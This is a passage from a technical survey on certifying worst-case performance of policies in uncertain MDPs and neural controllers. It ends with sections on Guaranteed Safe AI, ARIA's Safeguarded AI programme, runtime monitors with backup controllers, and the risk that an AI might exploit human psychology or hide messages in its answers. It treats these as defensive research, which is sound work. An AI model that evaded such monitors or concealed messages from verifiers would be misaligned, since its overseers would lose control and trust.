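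Finding the policy with the best percentile return is NP-hard in general. Petrik and Russel's Bayesian sets avoid an exact calculation by giving a lower bound on that return.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) explains why these objectives are harder to compute than the worst case. It treats the kernel as a single random draw, with independent rows for different states. Among measures of the resulting return that depend only on its distribution and never fall when the return rises, only the lowest and the highest return satisfy a Bellman equation.

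Ordinary dynamic programming doesn't generally compute even the average return over a family of environments exactly. Suppose a process earns 1 per step and continues with probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is ½. The average return is 2·ln 2, or 1.386, but a Bellman equation that uses the average X of ½ gives 1.333. The equation treats X as a fresh draw at every step, whereas X is fixed for each process, so those with a high X tend to continue for longer. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that store more than the current state, but it does imply that the worst case is the only cautious measure of this kind that ordinary dynamic programming computes exactly. This makes the worst case convenient to use, but doesn't show that it is the right quantity to guarantee.

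### Risk aversion as an adversary with a budget

The same measures can describe luck within a single known environment, which an expected return averages away. CVaR at level λ equals the lowest expected return when an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/λ, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. At λ = 5% the limit is 20, so the adversary can raise the probability of Environment 2 from 4% to 80%. A's expected return is then 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 10 = 2.8, as before. Grand-Clément states the general theorem for finitely many outcomes, which is that every coherent risk measure is a lowest expectation over some convex set of probability distributions. Coherent risk measures are defined by a few conditions, such as never penalizing diversification.

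In an MDP, the outcomes are whole trajectories. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of the transition by some factor. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that the adversary's limit then caps the product of these factors along any trajectory at 1/λ, so an adversary that raises probabilities a lot early on can raise them less later. Because this constraint links different states and times, the uncertainty set isn't rectangular.

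One can instead apply CVaR at every step to the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Each step then has its own limit of 1/λ, so the set is sa-rectangular and robust dynamic programming applies.

The two versions can give very different figures. Suppose a machine earns 1 with probability ½ on each of ten days, independently. The CVaR of the total at 50% is its average over the worst half of runs, which is 3.77. Applied day by day, CVaR at 50% counts only the worst half of each day's possible outcomes, in which the machine earns nothing, so the total is 0. If all ten results arrived together on the last day, the step-by-step figure would also be 3.77, even though the distribution of the total would be the same. Grand-Clément criticizes step-by-step measures for this dependence on timing.

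CVaR applied step by step can be less cautious than CVaR of the total return. For the robot in a known wind with p = 0.5, CVaR at 80% is 0.063 for the whole trip and 0.141 when applied at each bridge. The step-by-step figure therefore can't serve as a guarantee about the total. It is a correct certificate for the expected return when each step's probabilities can vary within the adversary's limits.

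Chow and colleagues also proposed a Bellman equation for finding the policy with the best total CVaR, with the current risk level stored in the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes this equation with a small counterexample. The equation lets the policy choose its actions after seeing how the adversary has divided its budget between states, which a real agent can't see. A similar recursion still works for evaluating a fixed policy.

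*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that the value computed by the dual decomposition is an upper bound on the CVaR that the resulting policy achieves. The value can therefore be too high, so it can't serve as a certificate. The paper also gives an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. Methods that instead store the reward accumulated so far don't have this flaw, but they need a state variable with no natural upper limit.

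### Replies to the charge of pessimism

Rigter and colleagues argue that worst-case planning can produce policies that do poorly in most of the possible environments, and that assuming independence makes this worse. Some of this pessimism comes from the set of environments, because a rectangular hull can contain impossible ones. Better data or a known link between parameters can shrink the set and raise the guarantee without changing the objective. For instance, if the data ruled out Environment 2, A's guarantee would rise from 1 to 10.

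Another remedy is to require a minimum return in the nominal environment, which is the best single estimate of the true one, and to maximize the worst-case return among policies that meet this requirement. Suppose Environment 1 is the nominal environment and the policy must earn at least 6 there. Tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between A and B gives 6 in Environment 1 and 1.5 in Environment 2. Compared with B, this lowers the guaranteed return by 0.5 and raises the nominal return by 4.

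A designer can also choose a policy by its average return or regret and reject it if its certified worst-case return falls below a safety floor. A meets a floor of 1, but only B meets a floor of 2. This approach requires only evaluating the chosen policy's worst case, and it lets the designer state openly how much harm is acceptable instead of minimizing harm regardless of the loss in average performance.

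A guarantee can also be relative to current practice. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for a policy that does at least as well as an existing baseline in every allowed environment. The usual test compares the new policy's lowest return with the baseline's highest, which is so strict that a baseline with returns ranging from 1 to 10 would fail against itself. Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within the same environment. In their example, the baseline earns 2 in one environment and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Neither alternative improves on the baseline in both environments, but choosing between them by coin toss raises the average return by half a point in each.

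Finding the best such improvement is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, because its return is then the same in every allowed environment. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline has generated plenty of data, but any remaining error in those probabilities weakens the guarantee.

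Preparing several policies reduces the need for compromise. Engelen and colleagues give the example of an actuator with an unknown slip between 0 and 1, where the chance of success falls with the square of the calibration error. The largest regret is 1/4 with one calibration, 1/16 with a set of three, and 1/64 with a set of five. In Lutz and colleagues' experiments, adding a second policy consistently reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero.

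Lutz and colleagues assume that the operator learns the true environment just before the start. Engelen and colleagues likewise assume in their regret figures that someone picks the best policy in the set. When they used an algorithm to search for that policy by trial and error in a simulated data centre, it had identified the best of ten policies in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials, although the policy it recommended was by then almost as good. An operator who can't tolerate poor results during those trials still needs a guaranteed minimum return for every policy in the set.

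## Can neural-network policies and advanced AI systems be certified this way?

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network that serves as a policy is therefore an explicit formula, and anyone who also has a model of the environment can try to prove a bound for the two together. But the formula may have thousands of kinks, so the short algebra used for the room heater no longer works.

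One unit is enough to show how the main methods work. Let the state be a number x, let the network lower it by 0.2·ReLU(x) at every step, and let w be a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1:

next x = x − 0.2·ReLU(x) + w

### Cutting the state space into cells

Robust dynamic programming needs a finite list of states. One route therefore divides the continuous state space into cells and treats each cell as a state of an interval MDP. The quantity to certify is often a reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching a target region in time without entering an unsafe one, as in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025). For a given network, the steps are:

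1. Divide the region of interest into a grid of boxes.
2. Bound the network's output over each box.
3. For every pair of boxes, bound the probability of moving from the first to the second, whatever the starting point in the first.
4. Run robust dynamic programming on these intervals.

Suppose w is uniformly distributed over its range. From x = 1.2, the next state is uniform between 0.86 and 1.06, so it exceeds 1 with probability 0.3. From x = 1.3, the probability is 0.7. A cell from 1.2 to 1.3 therefore gets the interval 0.3 to 0.7, even though the environment is known exactly. Splitting the cell at 1.25 gives two narrower intervals, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

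The resulting bound holds for the real system only if the intervals cover everything that system can do. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) formalizes this condition by requiring every real transition to have a matching abstract one. An abstract transition need not match a real one. The adversary in the interval MDP can pick a new point in the cell on every visit, so the bound is usually conservative.

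If nobody knows the dynamics exactly, the intervals can come from sampled trajectories or from a limit on how fast the dynamics change between nearby points. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an algorithm for each. With enough samples, the sampling algorithm gives each transition either a probability of exactly zero or an interval that excludes zero, though the guarantee then holds only with a stated probability. The other algorithm can produce intervals that start at zero, which leave open whether a transition is possible. That is a problem for goals without a discount factor, because the merging method of Meggendorfer and colleagues assumes that the adversary can't change which successors are possible.

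Tracking several state variables adds another source of error. Suppose two variables each move to the upper of two cells with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, independently of each other, and the policy succeeds if both end up in matching cells. The lowest chance of success is 0.42. An ordinary interval MDP stores one interval for each of the four combined cells, here 0.09 to 0.49, and these intervals allow a chance as low as 0.18. Factored models avoid this by keeping the variables' intervals separate. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also looks for tighter abstractions, because the bounds get looser as the number of variables grows.

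The number of cells sets the practical limit. Meggendorfer and colleagues' prototype could handle a million cells, which allows 31 divisions per variable with four variables, ten with six, and only three with twelve. The largest interval MDP in Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a Mars rover model with 191,868 states, corresponds to about 21 divisions per variable with four variables.

### Propagating bounds through the network and the dynamics

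Reachability analysis avoids the grid by computing, for each time step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. It then checks that none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region and that the last one lies inside the target. If the check succeeds, the policy succeeds under every allowed disturbance, so with a reward of 1 for success its worst-case value is exactly 1.

The simplest version replaces every quantity by a range. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves that ranges passed through a network's layers in this way always contain the true outputs. In the example, let x start between 1 and 2. ReLU(x) then also lies between 1 and 2, and treating the two as independent gives

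- lowest next x: 1 − 0.2·2 − 0.1 = 0.5
- highest next x: 2 − 0.2·1 + 0.1 = 1.9

But ReLU(x) can't be 2 when x is 1. For positive x the two are equal, so the next state is 0.8x + w, which lies between 0.7 and 1.7. The calculation has dropped a link between two quantities, just as the rectangular hull did for the robot's bridges, and has again produced a valid but loose bound. The looseness builds up over time:

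| Step | Exact range | Range from interval propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 1.70 | 0.50 to 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.46 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 1.27 | −0.46 to 2.00 |

After three steps, interval propagation can no longer show that x is positive.

Linear bound propagation keeps the link by carrying formulas in x instead of ranges. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose its output:

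αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

If the sign of its input is known, ReLU is itself a straight line, so the method loses no precision and recovers the exact ranges in the table. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading tool of this kind. The tool starts from the quantity to bound and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the input remains. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

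Linear bounds can still be too loose when several units interact. For example, the network output ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has a true minimum of 0 for x between −1 and 2, but the best linear bound is −2/3. Splitting the range at x = 1 closes this gap. The output is ReLU(x) to the left of the split, where the second unit is always off, and 2 − x to the right, where both units are on, and neither expression is negative on its part of the range. This method is called branch-and-bound, and the verifier splits every region where its bounds are still inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such regions at once.

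Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, applied this combination to the network and the dynamics together. Their tool, CLIPPER, can split the possible states at intermediate steps as well as at the start. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural-network controllers. Four of these have requirements that the controller actually violates. The other eight took the following times in CLIPPER and in CORA, the strongest rival:

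| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER, seconds | CORA, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | Inconclusive |
| Oscillator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
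| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

None of the six tools in the comparison certified the quadrotor. The largest systems certified have six state variables, although no tool certified the docking problem, which has only four. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for a 12-variable airplane in 14.6 seconds, but that controller violates its requirement and so could not be certified.

CORA probably does better on the unicycle and navigation problems because CLIPPER reports each set of states as an upright box. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. Ten such turns, each with a new box, multiply the area by about a thousand. CLIPPER makes up for this by splitting more, which takes time.

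The certificates also depend on how the tests model time. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, and a proof about the stepped model doesn't automatically hold between the steps or for the original equations. The adversary can change the disturbance at every step. A certifier can represent an unknown constant, such as a vehicle's mass, as an extra state variable that never changes. Linear bounds then preserve the fact that the mass is the same throughout, while axis-aligned boxes discard that information.

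### Training a function that a verifier can check

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, while a Lyapunov function covers any number because its value falls at every step. For a neural controller, designers usually train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function and then check it with a verifier.

Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN check inequalities over a box, but V may fall only on part of the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore certify the region inside the box where V is below some level ρ. For every x in the box, the verifier has to show that

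V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and next x is in the box

for some κ between 0 and 1. No path that starts in the region can then leave it, and V shrinks towards zero. For this to mean that the system settles at its target, V must be zero there and positive everywhere else.

With disturbances, V may rise by up to some amount ν at each step after shrinking by the factor 1 − κ. The region V ≤ ρ still traps the system if (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ, that is, if ρ is at least ν/κ. In the example, V(x) = ReLU(x) satisfies

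V(next x) ≤ 0.8·V(x) + 0.1

so κ = 0.2, ν = 0.1, and any level from 0.5 upwards will do. If x starts at or below 2, it never exceeds 2, however long the system runs. Interval propagation loses this after four steps, when its upper limit reaches 2.1. Because this V is zero for all negative x, it doesn't show that the state settles anywhere. It acts as a barrier function, which proves only that the system can't cross a boundary.

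In the usual training method, the designer trains the controller and V together, the verifier searches for a state that violates the inequality, and the designer adds any such state to the training data for the next round. Networks trained this way may satisfy the inequality and still be hard to verify. Certified training instead optimizes the bound that the verifier computes. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that this produced a model five times faster to verify for a drone moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables (its position, its tilt and their rates of change).

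*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by training on whole sets of states, so the barrier is valid once training converges. The test problems include a system with four variables. On a different test problem, training took about 40 passes on average, whereas a single cycle of training and verification in an older tool, FOSSIL, can involve up to 1,000 passes.

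Verification is still the hard part. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interval bounds are often too loose to be useful over large regions and that exact logical solvers don't scale. Its method limits how sharply the network can curve and uses this limit to bound V between tested points. The error of such a bound falls with the square of the cell's width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. In continuous time, the check usually leaves out a small region around the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero. The proof then shows only that the system reaches this region, not that it settles at the exact target. The controller may be safe even if training finds no valid V.

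### Adversarial training is a search

Many researchers who want robust policies skip verification and train against a simulated adversary, which searches for environments where the current policy does badly. The policy then learns to cope with them. This often produces better policies, but it proves nothing about environments the search misses.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) presents a method called RAPO. It trains the policy in a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those where the policy performs worst. A second adversary shifts probability towards next states with low values, but the altered probabilities must stay within a relative entropy of ε from the nominal ones.

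The formula behind the second adversary could support a certificate. For every η > 0,

lowest expected V ≥ −(1/η)·ln E[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η

where E is the average under the nominal probabilities. Suppose a step succeeds with nominal probability 0.9, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and ε = 0.1. At η = 1.15 the right-hand side is 0.743, which is the true minimum. At η = 3 it is 0.61, which is still valid but conservative. In RAPO a network guesses η, and a bad guess would do no harm to the validity of the bound.

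Other parts of the method remove the guarantee. V is a learned estimate and may be wrong. RAPO also estimates the average from sampled next states, and because −ln is convex, this makes the bound too high on average. The simulators are deterministic, so an adversary with a relative-entropy limit can only mix the outcomes they produce, and a payload halfway between two simulated payloads may lie outside the family. With finitely many simulators, RAPO therefore has the same kind of blind spots between sampled environments that Kim and Sreenath criticize in earlier methods. Kim and Sreenath show that this error shrinks as the number of simulators grows, but they don't report its size in their experiments.

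The test results are still good. In one task, a drone carries a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m, while the harder test used 0.5 kg, 1 m and random forces up to twice as strong. The errors below cover only flights that didn't crash.

| Training method | Error in training conditions, cm | Error in the harder test, cm | Crashes in the harder test |
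|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PPO) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Randomly varied parameters | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Focus on the worst runs (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Opposing agent (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Kim and Sreenath say that the crash rates of 12% and 16% come from 20 episodes, but neither rate corresponds to a whole number of crashes out of 20. If a policy completed 20 independent flights without crashing, its crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A policy that crashes on 12% of flights has about an 8% chance of completing 20 without a crash.

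The other main test varied the mass, inertia, friction and motor strength for a simulated two-legged walker, each from half to one and a half times its normal value. RAPO's returns declined much less at the extremes than those of the other methods. The test changed one parameter at a time, in 11 steps, so it left out most of the 14,641 possible combinations, including a heavy walker with weak motors on a slippery floor. These results are a good reason to choose RAPO's policy over the others, but certifying it would still require evaluating the finished policy with one of the three methods above. The verifiers already can't handle a quadrotor, and a load on a flexible cable adds more state variables.

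### The proposal for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the outputs meet the specification in the world model. The world model serves as the uncertainty set, since it may give only bounds for some quantities.

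An advanced AI system could propose a controller for a power grid together with a certificate, and a small program could check the certificate without analysing the AI system itself. As with the pump's list of values, the check is valid whatever produced the numbers. This avoids having to run bound propagation in a closed loop on a large AI model, which has far too many units for that. The difficulty then lies in the world model and the specification.

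*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, adds two safeguards for deployment. A monitor compares observations with the world model and switches to a backup system if they don't match. The verifier can also check a weaker property: that the system stays in states from which a simple backup controller could still recover it. This requires looking only a couple of steps ahead, because the backup takes over when the advanced controller is about to move the system out of those states.

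*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, describes another way to deal with the size of neural networks. In a toy case, an automated method turned a network that had learned to add numbers into readable Python code. Tegmark's team then proved the code correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data. He argues that the law should prohibit artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

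### What the British programme is building

The largest practical effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple led the programme at first. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes its original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

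In November 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed machine-learning systems for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, the programme's current director, says in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

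ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is focusing first on cybersecurity. It invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of the software's key properties, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much work. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, produced verified software that withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

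The plan still includes certificates for neural controllers. Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests training a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, that is much easier to check than to find. The plan also calls for a modelling language that covers continuous states and both probabilistic and non-probabilistic uncertainty. The programme ends in late 2027, and one of its open questions is how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other fields.

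### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the most detailed case against the proposal. He argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, and that a model of the physical world is only an approximation. For example, engineers used formal tools to show that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover was free of certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof did not address the other 80%.

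Ammann responds that a model need not be exact as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can still support a guarantee. But a model that allows too much, like an uncertainty set that is too wide, certifies nothing useful. One of Ammann's examples shows how hard soundness is to achieve in practice. A table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind learned in a simulator that approximates the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the approximation has no certified error bound.

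The objection is strongest where people are involved. Dickson argues that telling whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal requires less, for example a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That looks far more achievable, but it wouldn't cover harmful sequences that nobody has listed.

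Human psychology is even harder to model. One critic asked how anyone could construct a sound model of it, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. A model that allows any human response to a message would be sound, but almost no message would pass the check. Ammann proposes limiting what reaches people instead. If the verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, the AI system can only give that answer or withhold it, leaving no room for a hidden message. This works for mathematical or engineering problems with a single solution, but it rules out open conversation.

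Specifying harm is also difficult. Dickson points out that an authentic photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so even a perfect world model wouldn't settle what counts as misinformation. Ammann replies that a specification can be much narrower than a full account of human values, such as a list of conditions a particular system must never enter, which anyone can inspect. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that a specification may set a limit on the probability of harm, so Dickson is wrong to describe the aim as a failure rate of zero. These replies are persuasive for a power grid, where engineers can name the dangerous voltages, but they don't provide a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

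Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape and declined to be a co-author, calls it "vaporware" because it hasn't been demonstrated. In comments on Ammann's response, he says that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the proposal is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that it is needed. He is wrong to consider monitoring pointless for anyone who truly has a guarantee, because a proof holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't.

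Advocates expect AI to do most of the work of building models and proofs. Dickson doubted in 2024 that such help would arrive in time. Progress since then supports the advocates on writing proofs, and ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning strand for that reason. But ARIA's programme has turned first to software, where the specification and the relevant environment are unusually easy to write down. That choice fits Hatfield-Dodds's view of where the approach works. Writing proofs faster doesn't by itself produce a sound model of how people will react to what an AI system does.
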